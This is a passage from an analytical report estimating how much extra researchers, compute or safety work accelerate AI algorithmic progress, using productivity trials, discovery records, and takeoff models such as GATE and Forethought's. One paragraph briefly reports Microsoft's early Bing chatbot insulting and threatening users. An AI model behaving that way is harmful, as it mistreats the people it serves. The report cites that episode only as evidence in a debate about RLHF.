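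Most of the difference comes from the weight on labour. If compute's elasticity equalled its two-thirds share of research spending, a tenfold cut in compute would slow research by a factor of 4.6. One explanation is that spending shares understate the value of researchers. As Greenblatt and Lifland point out, AI companies can't really get faster or much better staff by paying more, so they may spend less on researchers than they would like. But the median answers to OpenAI's trade-off questions (30% of compute or 40% of headcount) give compute more weight than labour. If losing either would slow research equally, and the exponents add up to 1, compute has an elasticity of 0.59 and labour 0.41.

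A tenfold cut is also a large change, so the elasticity it implies may not hold for small changes. If σ is 0.7, each further cut in compute slows progress more than the last, and a 2.5-fold slowdown from a tenfold cut implies an elasticity of only 0.29 at today's mix of researchers and chips. Researchers have some experience to go on, since many worked with a tenth of their present compute a few years ago. However, they were working on smaller models then, and easier improvements were still available.

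### How well people judge their own productivity

Experienced people can misjudge even their own work. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomized trial that METR ran between February and June 2025. Sixteen developers chose 246 tasks in open-source projects they had worked on for five years on average. For each task, the researchers decided at random whether the developer could use AI tools. When AI was allowed, most developers used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

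Before they started, the developers predicted that AI would cut the time per task by 24%. Afterwards, they believed AI had cut the time by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers therefore thought they had worked 1.25 times as fast with AI as without it, when they had worked 0.84 times as fast.

Outside experts did worse. Economists predicted a 39% saving and machine-learning experts 38%. Some of the machine-learning experts worked at frontier AI companies, as did the people Forethought interviewed. But a wrong prediction about a coding tool doesn't show whether the interviewees' estimates for abundant labour are too high or too low, because those estimates depend mostly on their views on waiting times and chips, which the trial did not test.

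Becker and colleagues stress that the slowdown was specific to its setting. The developers knew their large, demanding projects extremely well, which left AI less to contribute. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier trial at Google in which AI reduced the time 96 engineers needed for a complex task by about 21%, with a wide confidence interval.

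METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. In its February update, METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced the time per task by 18% for the returning developers (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and by 4% for the new ones (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so neither result rules out that AI made no difference.

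By then, it had become hard to find people willing to work without AI. Some developers declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed were holding back tasks they did not want to do without it. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him twenty. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably discouraged others. Developers who ran several agents at once also had trouble reporting how long a task took. METR thinks its estimates are likely too low and are only very weak evidence of how much AI's effect has grown since early 2025.

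Surveys don't require people to give up AI, but they depend entirely on self-reports. In a survey published in May 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers, including 71 researchers and 87 software engineers, how AI affected the speed and value of their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median reported gain in value was only 1.4- to 2-fold, depending on how METR worded the question.

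Speed can rise more than value because people take on tasks that AI has made quick. Suppose a researcher spends a tenth of her week building a website with AI that would have taken 30 times as long without it, and does the rest of her work as before. Her week's work would have taken 3.9 weeks without AI (0.9 + 0.1 × 30), so she is 3.9 times as fast. But if the website is of little use, her research has hardly gained. Value is therefore the better measure of effective labour, though people find it harder to judge.

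Even the answers about value may be too high. METR's own staff, who know the results of the first trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also looked closely at seven respondents who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could inspect public work by two of them, and concluded that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those with strong views about AI may have been more likely to do so. The twelvefold gain reported in Anthropic's staff polls is open to the same doubts. An elasticity calculated from overstated gains is too low, because the same speed-up came from less extra labour than people reported.

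The trials and the survey measure how AI tools affect individuals. They show nothing about how long a larger team would wait for chips, and almost nothing about how much of its work would be duplicated. One part of the survey came close to addressing duplication. METR asked how many people with the same skills, but without AI, a team would need to replace the respondent. It also asked how many months the respondent would need to produce the same value alone without AI. METR expected higher answers to the first question, because people who work in parallel have to coordinate, but the answers were not clearly higher. Either respondents expected little loss from working in parallel, or they didn't consider it.

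## Counterfactual adjustments: what would have been discovered anyway

The estimates so far assume that the extra effort adds to what would have happened anyway. But a new hire may take a post that somebody else would have filled, and a new method may be one that another team was about to find. Other effects can increase the speedup, since a published method can help every developer and cheaper training may lead companies to buy more chips.

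The duplication and depletion parameters in Jones's formula already account for part of what would have been discovered anyway. Deducting for independent discovery from a time lead calculated with the formula would count that part twice. The deduction belongs in estimates for a single project or person, which start from the size of one improvement.

### Displaced candidates

When a funder creates research posts, some of the people who fill them would have worked on algorithms anyway. The new posts push up pay, which draws people into the field but also makes other employers hire fewer. Suppose that when pay rises by 1%, the number of qualified people who want to do this work rises by a%, and the number other employers hire falls by b%. Each new post then adds a/(a + b) of a researcher to the field. If a and b are equal, each post adds half a researcher. If a is zero, because no more qualified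 people exist at any pay, the funder only hires researchers away from other employers.

A person who enters the field increases the total number of researchers by b/(a + b). Her arrival lowers pay slightly, so employers hire more people in total, but a few others leave or never join.

The values of a and b for AI researchers are unknown. For the best-known researchers, a is probably close to zero over a year or two. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reports that frequent departures can leave companies repeatedly paying for the same small group of people. Departures also interrupt projects and unsettle colleagues, so spending money on poaching could reduce the field's total effort. For less experienced people, a must be higher, because frontier companies have roughly doubled their staff each year.

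If the number of posts is fixed, a new researcher takes a post from the runner-up, who takes one from somebody else, and so on until someone leaves the field. The field gains the new researcher's output and loses that of the person who leaves. If that person would have produced a tenth as much as she does, the net gain is 90% of her output, even though another good candidate would have filled her post.

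### Independent discovery

*Are Inventions Inevitable?* (Ogburn and Thomas, 1922) lists 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people made independently, including calculus and the telephone. *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (Merton, 1961) examines 264 such cases, of which 179 involved two people or teams, 51 involved three, and 17 involved four. Merton suspected that there were more cases that went unrecorded, because researchers often abandon a project when they learn that somebody else has finished it.

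The historian Derek de Solla Price noticed that Merton's counts of multiple discoveries look like the result of chance. If 1,000 blindfolded people each reach for one of 1,000 apples on a tree, two people will reach for the same apple in about 184 cases, three in 61 and four in 15. In this analogy, each person has a 37% chance of being the only one to reach for their apple, and a 63% chance that someone else would have made the discovery without them. The fit is suggestive, but lists of multiple discoveries can't show how many discoveries only one person ever came close to making.

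Even when somebody else would have made the same discovery, it matters how much later they would have made it. In Merton's collection, about a fifth of the discoveries came within a year of each other, and about a third were at least ten years apart. Gaps should be shorter in a field that grows as fast as AI. Suppose that if research effort stayed at today's level, somebody else would have an even chance of finding a certain method within two years. If effort instead triples every year and the chance of finding the method rises in proportion, they would have an even chance of finding it within 13 months.

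Machine learning has several documented cases with much shorter gaps:

- Kingma and Welling published the variational autoencoder, a network that learns to generate new examples of its training data, in December 2013. Rezende, Mohamed and Wierstra published essentially the same method less than a month later.
- Three groups published closely related versions of flow matching, a way to train image generators, between early September and early October 2022.
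- A Google team described speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts text for a large one to check, in November 2022. A DeepMind team that had worked independently published the same technique about two months later.

These gaps are too short to be typical. Once a method is public, nobody can discover it independently, so a team that would have needed another three years never shows up in the record. There was a long gap for the rule for dividing compute between model size and training data. The correction came 26 months after OpenAI's mistaken version, although every developer of large models had a strong reason to look for one.

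For a single improvement, the adjustment factor is the time until someone else would have found it, divided by the period of interest. If a team finds a method six months early and the period is two years, the factor is 6/24, or 0.25. After those six months, the only benefit is that the team that would have found it later could work on something else.

### Secret and published results

If a company keeps a method secret, only its own models improve until others imitate the method or find it themselves. Suppose the company does a quarter of the field's work, its rivals can imitate the method after four months, and they would have found it on their own after six. The company benefits for all six months and the rest of the field for two. The secret method then brings half the benefit of immediate publication (0.25 + 0.75 × 2/6 = 0.5). If imitation took longer than six months, it would bring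 only a quarter.

This factor applies to the field as a whole. If we instead want to know when the most capable model will reach some level, a secret method counts in full if the leading company has it, and not at all if the company that has it stays behind.

The best data on imitation compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier estimated the lag at three months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports longer lags of six to seven months for cyber capabilities and about seven months for working out how to assemble furniture from photos.

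*How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers have not seen, and concludes that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. A gap of four months would then become seven or eight. Some of that difference may come from third-party hosting services that run the open models badly.

The time open models take to catch up with closed ones also varies from case to case. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that the open model Llama 3 405B took more than a year to match GPT-4. DeepSeek-R1, the first really capable open reasoning model, came out only four months after OpenAI's o1-preview.

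Imitating a method can take much less time than discovering it. DeepSeek's researchers knew from o1-preview that reasoning models worked, so they didn't have to risk spending a year on an approach that might fail. Imitators can also hire people who know the method, read what has leaked or been published, and train on the leader's outputs. The lag is also measured from the leader's release of a model, which may come months after its researchers made the discovery. On the other hand, open developers often have fewer chips, which accounts for part of their lag, and closed rivals may be closer to the leader than open developers are. The four months is therefore a rough estimate of how long a company can keep an advantage, but it is little help in estimating when anyone else would have found the company's methods without its example.

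Secrecy also wastes effort, because rivals spend time and chips on problems somebody has already solved. Companies seem to believe openness would speed up the field. Anthropic, for example, defended its redactions of METR's report by saying the details would help other developers.

### Induced spending on chips

Epoch AI argues that better algorithms lead companies to buy more chips, for two reasons. Better algorithms make a large training run more worthwhile because the resulting model will be more capable, which Epoch AI calls the performance effect. They also make AI services cheaper and better, so customers use them in place of other things, such as human labour (the substitution effect). Many commentators expected companies to buy fewer chips when DeepSeek trained its V3 model with about a tenth of the compute of comparable models.

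Whether total spending on chips rises depends on how strongly demand responds to price. Suppose buyers want η% more effective compute when it becomes 1% cheaper. A 1% rise in A makes effective compute about 1% cheaper, so demand rises by η%. The better algorithm supplies 1%, and additional chips have to supply the remaining (η − 1)%. The total gain in effective compute is therefore η times the gain from the algorithm alone. If η is 1.5, a method that makes algorithms 10% more efficient also leads companies to use about 5% more chips. If η is 0.5, they would use about 5% fewer.

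Epoch AI states the condition as an elasticity of substitution between AI and other goods above 1. The two elasticities are almost equal as long as AI is a small part of the economy. Its main evidence is that spending on AI compute rose more than a thousandfold while algorithms were improving rapidly. This shows that better algorithms don't always shrink the market, but it doesn't show that η is above 1. Spending also rose because products sold well, chips improved and investors expected more, and it might have risen even faster if training had stayed expensive.

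Epoch AI's history of computing shows that the response of spending to cheaper computation can change. Spending on computers rose from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1% of American GDP in 2000, then declined as a share of GDP even though computation kept getting cheaper. Epoch AI attributes the decline to saturated markets, and expects AI to avoid a similar decline if it can replace workers across the economy. American wages make up about 60% of GDP, a hundred times the share spent on computing hardware.

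An η above 1 thus seems plausible for the coming years, though perhaps not for the coming months. Chip factories and power plants take years to build, so a sudden rise in demand would mostly raise prices. The kind of method also matters, because methods that still help at the largest scale, like V3's, encourage companies to train bigger models, while distillation mainly lets others copy existing capabilities cheaply.

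### Combining the adjustments

In this example, which uses illustrative values, a team finds a method that makes algorithms 10% more efficient. That equals 32 days of ordinary progress if efficiency triples each year.

| Adjustment | What the factor measures | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement | share of the project's labour that is new to the field | 0.5 |
| Independent discovery | months until others find the method, divided by 24 | 0.25 |
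| Secrecy | benefit compared with immediate publication | 1 if published, 0.5 if secret |
| Spending on chips | total gain in effective compute divided by the direct gain | 1 to 1.5 |

Multiplying 32 days by these factors gives a lead that averages four to six days over the two years if the team publishes the method, and two to three days if it keeps the method secret. Independent discovery makes the largest difference and is the hardest factor to estimate. If nobody else would have found the method within two years, publishing it would give an average lead of 16 to 24 days.

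For a permanent 10% increase in the whole field's effort, only displacement, secrecy and spending on chips need a separate adjustment. If people already working in the field fill half of the new jobs, effort rises by 5% instead of 10%. In the earlier example (r = 1.2, λ = 0.5), the lead after one year is then 7 days instead of 14, and it approaches 19 days instead of 38.

### Estimates for one small project

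*A BOTEC estimating the effects of an AI capabilities project*, a forum post, gives a back-of-the-envelope calculation (BOTEC) for an engineer building a tool to automate part of coding. It assumes that the project takes 0.2 years of full-time work, or 400 hours, and affects AI timelines as much as an average project of that size. The author concludes that the project would bring dangerous AI closer, shortening the lives of people now alive by a total of about 17 years, or 370 hours for every hour worked.

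A loss of 17 years implies a tiny change in timing. Divided among eight billion people, it is 0.07 seconds each. If AI had a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone, bringing the date forward by 0.7 seconds would cause the same expected loss.

A commenter in the EA Forum discussion of the *BOTEC* post objected that what matters is frontier research, most of which happens at the main AI companies. The average project might even slow AI down by distracting people from that research, although it might also bring newcomers into the field. The commenter would want to know whether researchers at the leading companies would use this tool. The author accepted the point and agreed that an average over all projects is weak evidence about this one. If the engineer would otherwise have joined a leading company, the side project might delay AI on balance.

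Frontier work could advance algorithms far more than average work. Under the assumptions used earlier for one researcher among 5,000 (a square-root response and a one-third share for labour), 400 hours of frontier work would bring algorithms forward by about three and a half minutes, 300 times the 0.7 seconds for average work. Neither figure is reliable, but the size of the gap suggests that the kind of work matters more than the number of hours.

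### How many researchers would have to leave

*notfnofn's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, discusses how many researchers would have to quit to halve frontier progress over the next year, if someone could choose the best ones to leave and companies could hire replacements. One reply estimated that if the departures were random, the number of researchers would have to fall by a factor of about 15, for example from 1,000 to 66 at Anthropic. The person who replied thought this might be an overestimate, even though they had been generous about the importance of labour.

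If a 15-fold cut in labour halves the pace of progress, the elasticity of the pace to labour is ln(2)/ln(15), or 0.26. This calculation makes more sense for algorithmic progress than for progress as a whole, because algorithms account for only 42% of the growth in effective compute at the growth rates used earlier. Stopping all algorithmic research would therefore cut that growth by less than half, unless the missing researchers were also needed to put new chips to use.

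In a comment recorded in Coelho's *Vim vs. VSCode*, the person who asked the question suggested allowing for unequal talent by assuming 10,000 researchers, of whom the best 20% make 80% of the contributions. If the same pattern holds further up the scale (a Pareto distribution), the best 1% make 53%. The table shows how many researchers would have to leave, without being replaced, for the pace of progress to halve.

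| Cut in labour that halves the pace | Departures if people leave at random | Departures if the best leave first |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold (pace proportional to labour) | 5,000 | 67 |
| 4-fold (square-root rule) | 7,500 | about 1,260 |
| 15-fold (estimate in the thread) | about 9,330 | about 6,080 |

Skewed talent reduces the number in every row, by a factor of 75 in the first row but only 1.5 in the last. When the pace of progress responds weakly to labour, losing the 67 best researchers, who make half of all contributions, slows progress by only 16%. The popular idea that about a hundred people determine the pace of AI is therefore true only if talent is very unequal and progress responds strongly to labour.

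The 80/20 split is a guess, though the NanoGPT speedrun, where two contributors held 25 of 82 records, also suggests large differences between people. Some of the apparent difference in talent comes from the resources that companies give their stars. If a star leaves, her chips go to a colleague who may do nearly as well with them. In Merton's study, Lord Kelvin, one of the most productive physicists of his time, took part in at least 32 multiple discoveries. An exceptional person may therefore make many discoveries sooner than others would, but few that others would have missed.

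Skewed talent also changes how much a funder gains from additional posts. If the most productive researchers are already employed and new hires resemble the less productive half of the field, each new hire contributes 18% as much as the average researcher. Hiring 10% more people would then raise effective labour by only 1.8%. A funder who finds one overlooked researcher in the top 1% would add as much as 53 average hires.

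### Safety research that also advances AI

Some AI safety researchers have also made AI more capable through their work. The main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 and defended that choice in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023).

Christiano expects safety research to account for a small part of progress in capabilities, because few people do it, they are not trying to speed up AI, and simultaneous work has diminishing returns. He also thinks others would have developed RLHF once it became commercially important. His "wild guess" is that his work sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent during those four years and brought powerful AI forward by a few days, which is consistent because 0.3% of four years is just over four days.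 This would make him far more influential than an average researcher, and he guesses he was among the hundred people who did most to accelerate AI, though not the top ten.

He also argues that holding RLHF back would have delayed AI by less than it seems. People would have underestimated AI for longer, then invested faster once they noticed what it could do. He thinks such effects cancel most of the benefit of a delay. Jones's formula supports a similar claim about research, since it implies that the lead from a temporary burst of effort fades within a few years.

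Oliver Habryka replied in the comments that RLHF was the main difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft. He estimated its effect at about $10 billion of additional investment in AI. Christiano answered that ChatGPT succeeded mostly because it was easy to use and because the public had not noticed how good language models had become. He thought ordinary training on examples of good conversations would have had a similar effect, and that the release of GPT-4 would have closed the gap in public perception anyway.

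The two came closer to agreeing when they compared their numbers. Habryka was counting $200–500 billion of total AI investment, so $10 billion would increase it by 2% to 5%. Christiano accepted that figure and estimated that the increase would bring advanced AI forward by one to two weeks, or by less than a week if it lasted only a year. He put the whole effect of releasing ChatGPT at one to four weeks. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks, because he thought the additional money went much more directly into building general AI and gave more weight to the race between companies.

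The formula for the maximum lead allows a rough check. If all inputs otherwise grow 2.5-fold a year, permanently increasing them by 2% to 5% brings progress forward by at most 8 to 19 days, in line with Christiano's one to two weeks. A lead of 8 to 16 weeks would need a permanent increase of 15% to 33%. Habryka assumes that this money counts three to five times as much as the average dollar, which makes the increase equivalent to 6% to 25%. His estimate therefore requires either a value in the upper part of that range or a large effect from the race.

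They also disagreed about what would have replaced RLHF. Habryka pointed to Microsoft's first Bing chatbot, which insulted and threatened users in early 2023. One outside observer guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, which would mean the next best method was not good enough for a product. Another commenter blamed poor training data and noted that earlier models trained without RLHF had behaved better. The example is weak evidence for either side, because it rests on a guess about how Microsoft trained the chatbot.

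Another critic argued that if RLHF was inevitable, Christiano's work on it made no difference, good or bad. Christiano replied that making things happen sooner is the main effect of most work in science and engineering. He is right, but his point applies to harms as well as benefits. If other researchers would have developed RLHF a year later, the early work brought forward both the safety research that builds on it and whatever it contributed to ChatGPT.

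RLHF could also have larger effects in future than it had in 2023. *Compendium of problems with RLHF* lists RLHF's side effects on capabilities among its drawbacks, and warns that developers could use reinforcement learning to make models much more capable. Companies have since invested heavily in reinforcement learning, although much of it rewards correct answers to maths and coding problems and needs no human ratings. Christiano thinks RLHF is a weaker part of the case against safety researchers than the fact that people motivated by safety helped to train large language models.

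## Combined models: estimates for small and large additions of effort

Estimating the effect of extra effort requires values for several parameters: the weight of labour, its dependence on chips, the overlap between parallel projects and how fast effort would have grown anyway. Several groups have built models that combine such values. Most wanted to know when AI would automate research and what would happen next, so a forecaster has to calculate the effect of a modest addition of effort from their equations.

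### GATE: research effort as a sum of money

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) simulates how AI could automate the world economy. Investment pays for chips and research, which determine effective compute. Effective compute determines which tasks AI can do, and the resulting growth in output funds more investment. For algorithms, GATE uses Jones's formula with total spending on software research as the only input. It doesn't separate spending on researchers from spending on experimental compute, so a shortage of chips for experiments can't slow research in the model.

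The default λ is 0.14, the product of two numbers. The first is 0.4, the estimate from computer chess. The second is 0.35, the percentage by which research labour rises when spending rises by 1%. With these values, doubling research spending speeds up algorithmic progress by 10%, and a tenfold increase speeds it up by 38%. The possible values run from 0.0625 (0.25 × 0.25) to 1, so a doubling could speed up progress by as little as 4% or as much as 100%. (GATE's parameter table prints 0.14 as the lowest value and 0.0625 as the default, but the derivation in the text implies the reverse.)

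The default is probably too low for an AI company because it counts only the labour that extra money buys. AI companies spend most of their research budgets on compute, which also adds to research effort. GATE's starting budget of $5 billion a year also leaves out compute. It is based on 50,000 researchers paid $100,000 each, while OpenAI alone spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024.

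Progress in GATE also slows as algorithms approach a maximum efficiency. The pace is proportional to the remaining distance on a logarithmic scale. If algorithms can improve at most ten-thousandfold, this effect halves the pace by the time they have improved a hundredfold, in addition to the usual depletion. Epoch AI calls the maximum highly speculative and allows values from 50 to 100 million. One of its arguments suggests that developers could train an image classifier with ten billion times less compute than the best one took.

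### Forethought: research after full automation

Forethought's simulation, by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, starts when AI systems have taken over all research at a company. It combines labour and experimental compute in a Cobb–Douglas function and holds compute fixed. Labour is proportional to software quality, since better software means more and better AI researchers.

Davidson and Houlden estimate that an initial 900-fold increase in labour, the same increase as in the interviews described earlier, would immediately make software progress 2 to 32 times as fast, with a median of 8. The median implies an elasticity of 0.31, and the ends of the range imply 0.10 and 0.51. If the median elasticity also held for small additions, 10% more researchers without extra chips would speed up progress by 3%, and twice as many would speed it up by 24%.

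After the initial jump, r determines whether progress keeps accelerating. At the median r of 1.2 and an elasticity of 0.31, each doubling of software efficiency takes 3.5% less time than the one before. At the low-end r of 0.4, each doubling takes 38% longer. Even in the median case, the acceleration ends because the simulation lowers r as software approaches its limits. Davidson and Houlden place those limits 6 to 16 orders of magnitude away. If they are ten orders of magnitude away, r falls from 1.2 to 1 after five or six doublings, and progress slows from then on.

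In about 60% of the simulations, AI advances at least as much in one year as it would in three years at recent rates, and in about 20%, at least as much as it would in ten. Because Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent progress to software, three years of total progress requires six years' worth of software improvements. They describe the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the exact numbers. The results also depend heavily on the Cobb–Douglas function, which sets no ceiling on research effort.

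### The AI Futures model: coding and research taste

The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) divides research labour into coding and research taste, the ability to choose good research directions, select experiments and learn from the results. Automated coding lets a company set up experiments faster, but the benefit shrinks as compute for the experiments becomes scarce. Better taste makes each experiment more useful, so it can speed up progress without more chips.

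In the model's fastest scenarios, improving taste alone makes each doubling of capabilities quicker than the last. This happens if AI systems' taste improves faster than good ideas get harder to find. In other simulations the acceleration fades until the company gets more compute. The model gives a 26% chance that superintelligence follows within a year of full coding automation when run with the parameters of Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters behind it. His overall judgement raises this to 30%, and raises the chance that it follows within three years from 43% to 60%, partly because companies with abundant labour could shift to research that needs fewer experiments.

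The December 2025 version puts full automation of coding three to five years later than the forecasters' previous model did, mostly because they lowered their estimates of how much partly automated research speeds up progress. They warn that only some of their parameter values come from data and the rest are intuitive guesses. Still, separating coding from the choice of experiments is useful for judging small additions of effort. If experiments are the scarce input, a researcher who chooses better experiments adds more than one who writes code faster, and coding agents widen that difference.

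### When the feedback loop sustains itself

When AI systems do research, better algorithms produce better models, and better models add research effort. Cunningham and colleagues call progress self-sustaining if this loop alone, with no growth in staff or chips, keeps accelerating it. In their model, that requires:

return to research effort × gain in effort per unit of capability × gain in capability per unit of algorithmic efficiency > 1

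All three terms are elasticities. The first is r, which they set at 1 by assuming that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple each year. The third is 6.5, which they estimate from the relationship between models' training compute and their ECI scores, measuring capability as the exponential of the ECI. This means that a 1% improvement in algorithms raises a model's score by 0.065 points, and a doubling raises it by 4.5 points.

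The second term then has to exceed 1/6.5, or 0.15, which means that a model scoring one point higher would have to make research about 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Opus 4.7. If switching to it added 15% to research effort, the 0.065 points from a 1% improvement in algorithms would add 1% to effort. If r is 1, that would eventually improve algorithms by another 1%, which is just enough to sustain the loop.

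To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. They assume that AI made little difference to research then. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded (1.09^16 ≈ 4). Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, so 9% is better treated as an upper estimate.

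A 9% gain is 60% of the 15% threshold at which the loop would sustain itself. But the threshold depends on r. If r is 1.9, Ho and Whitfill's estimate for language models, the threshold falls to 8%, and a 9% gain would be enough. If r is 0.83, as in computer chess, the threshold rises to 19%.

Ramez Naam argues that the loop is five to ten times too weak. The survey-based estimate implies a much smaller shortfall, but it treats a gain in staff productivity as an equal gain in research effort. If labour's share is one third and compute stays fixed, quadrupling labour raises research effort only 1.6-fold, or 2.9% per ECI point, which is about five times too little.

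Cunningham and colleagues also describe a way to calculate the second term from spending, by multiplying the share of research spending that goes to running AI agents by how much a better model is worth relative to more copies of the same one. They estimate this relative value at 0.15 to 0.3 per ECI point, based on an older study of the trade-off between training models and running them. If agents account for 10% of research spending, the gain is 1.5% to 3% per point, which is a tenth to a fifth of the threshold. If they account for half, the gain could just reach the threshold. The actual share is unknown, so Naam's range is plausible, but it could soon be out of date because companies are rapidly expanding their use of agents.

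### The case that the threshold is near

Chan and colleagues accept that AI's contribution to research has not reached the threshold, but think newer systems are probably approaching it. This is partly because the amount of work AI does is growing quickly. At Anthropic, for example, AI did 1% of research and development work under only broad human supervision in March 2026, and 26% by August. Chan and colleagues also cite tentative extrapolations in which AI systems can carry out months-long research projects by mid-2028. With the compute one leading company has today, expert-level AI systems could supply the labour of at least millions of top researchers, provided they cost no more to run than current systems.

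Chan and colleagues calculate that progress would become ten times as fast within about 1.5 years if r stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 after full automation and nothing else held research back. This condition is demanding because those values of r describe labour and compute growing together, whereas in this scenario only labour grows. At a given r, the time needed is also inversely proportional to λ. Their average λ is 1.40, far above the chess estimate of 0.39. If they used that average here, replacing it with the chess estimate would turn 1.5 years into more than five.

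They cite Cunningham and colleagues for the claim that the threshold is approaching, so it is not a second measurement. But Cunningham and colleagues agree that the loop is getting stronger, and point out that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped research far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Their 9% is an average over 16 points, and the latest point may have been worth more than the first.

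An acceleration could also stall. Suppose training has two steps that use equal amounts of compute, and AI is good at improving only one. Even if that step no longer needed any compute, the other would still need half the original total, so efficiency could at most double. Similarly, if a program uses chips at 50% of their capacity, better code can at most double its speed. Such limits would produce what Cunningham and colleagues call growth spurts, in which progress accelerates while AI works through the improvements it is good at finding and then slows. The acceleration could also be mostly limited to tasks that are easy to check, such as coding and mathematics.

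### More tasks or cheaper AI labour

Measuring research effort as a single number makes quantity and quality interchangeable. Tadepalli objects that, in such a model, enough first-year computer science students would outperform Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, how much work it does on those tasks with a given amount of compute.

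AI progress can sustain its own acceleration only if AI's capability and efficiency both improve fast enough, which in Tadepalli's model means that the return for each must exceed 1. If AI becomes more efficient but can't take on new tasks, the remaining human tasks hold research back. If it takes on new tasks without becoming more efficient, the company has to spread the same chips over more work. Tadepalli's return is 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency. In his simulations, efficiency has the lower return in 80% of cases, and both returns exceed 1 in 49%. He warns against treating the 49% as a probability, because it depends on input ranges that he chose to cover the published estimates.

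He measures capability by combining METR's time horizons with the distribution of task lengths. With his central value for that distribution, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the research work that only people could do before. The work left to people limits how much even unlimited AI labour could add. He takes his elasticity of substitution between tasks, 0.61, from GATE. At that value, unlimited AI labour could raise total research effort to at most 2.2 times that of the human researchers alone if AI can do 26% of tasks, 5.9 times if it can do half, and about 370 times if it can do 90%.

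The value of an additional human researcher therefore depends on whether people do the same work as agents. If they do, and agents supply three quarters of it, 10% more people add only 2.5% to total labour. If people do the tasks that agents can't and agents are plentiful, research effort in Tadepalli's model rises almost in proportion to the number of people, so 10% more people add nearly 10%. The model leaves out experimental compute, and a shortage of chips would reduce the gain in both cases.

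### What feedback does to an early gain

Suppose extra effort improves algorithms by 1% and the feedback loop has 60% of the strength it needs to sustain itself. The better algorithms lead to a further gain of 0.6%, which leads to another 0.36%, and so on, for a total of 2.5%. If the loop had its full strength, the successive gains would not shrink. By the same logic, with the loop at 60%, a permanent doubling of people and chips with r at 1 would eventually multiply A by 5.7 instead of 2.

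But the loop doesn't change the time lead, as long as staff and chips grow independently of AI progress. In Jones's formula, reaching any given level of A takes a fixed amount of cumulative research by people and chips. Help from AI reduces that amount by the same proportion with or without the extra effort. Extra effort therefore brings the date forward by as much as it would without the loop, although the same lead gives a larger gain in A when algorithms improve faster. GATE's maximum efficiency likewise reduces the gain in A without changing the time lead at any level that algorithms can still reach. For the same reason, disagreement about the value of r, which largely determines whether an intelligence explosion is possible, has no direct effect on the time leads below.

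Better models also bring in revenue and investment, which pay for more staff and chips. Cunningham and colleagues include this feedback in an extended model but expect it to work more slowly. If companies expanded only in response to better AI, a burst of extra effort would give a permanent lead, because every later expansion would also happen earlier. The lead from a permanent increase in effort would keep growing. If half of the growth in staff and chips were a response to AI progress, the limit on the lead from a permanent increase would be twice what it would be without this feedback. Investors' expectations, wages and the construction of power plants also affect how fast companies grow, so the true effect is probably between no feedback and a permanent lead.

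### Estimates for four sizes of addition

The estimates use three sets of parameters. The pessimistic set combines unfavourable values from the literature, and the optimistic set combines favourable ones. Several parameters are unlikely to all be that unfavourable or that favourable together, so these two sets are better read as bounds on reasonable estimates than as forecasts.

| Input | Pessimistic | Central | Optimistic | Source |
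|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplication parameter (λ) | 0.25 | 0.39 | 1 | Epoch AI for the outer values, before its adjustment for spending; Erdil and colleagues for chess |
| Labour's share of research effort | 25% | 33% | 55% | Ho and Whitfill; Greenblatt for 55% |
| Substitution between researchers and chips (σ) | 0.5 | 0.83 | 1 | Low end of the models Tadepalli cites; low end of Davidson's range; Forethought |
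| Growth of research effort without the addition | 3.7-fold a year | 3.2-fold a year | 1.8-fold a year | Ho and Whitfill (OpenAI's compute; its staff and compute; papers) |

All estimates also assume that only half of the added effort is new to the field. This is the illustrative displacement factor from the previous section, and no source measures it. One added researcher therefore counts as half a researcher, a 10% increase as 5%, a doubling as a 50% increase, and a tenfold increase as 5.5-fold. As before, the single researcher joins a field of 5,000.

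The following table gives calculated values, not measurements. The increases in effort are permanent and grow with the field. Each cell gives, in order, the immediate increase in the pace of algorithmic progress, the time lead after one year, and the limit on that lead.

| Addition | Pessimistic | Central | Optimistic | Largest influence on the first-year lead; on the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
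| One researcher | 0.0006%; 3 minutes; 10 minutes | 0.0013%; 5 minutes; 15 minutes | 0.0055%; 22 minutes; 49 minutes | λ; growth of effort and labour's share |
| One researcher, with compute | 0.0025%; 11 minutes; 40 minutes | 0.0039%; 16 minutes; 45 minutes | 0.01%; 40 minutes; 89 minutes | λ; growth of effort |
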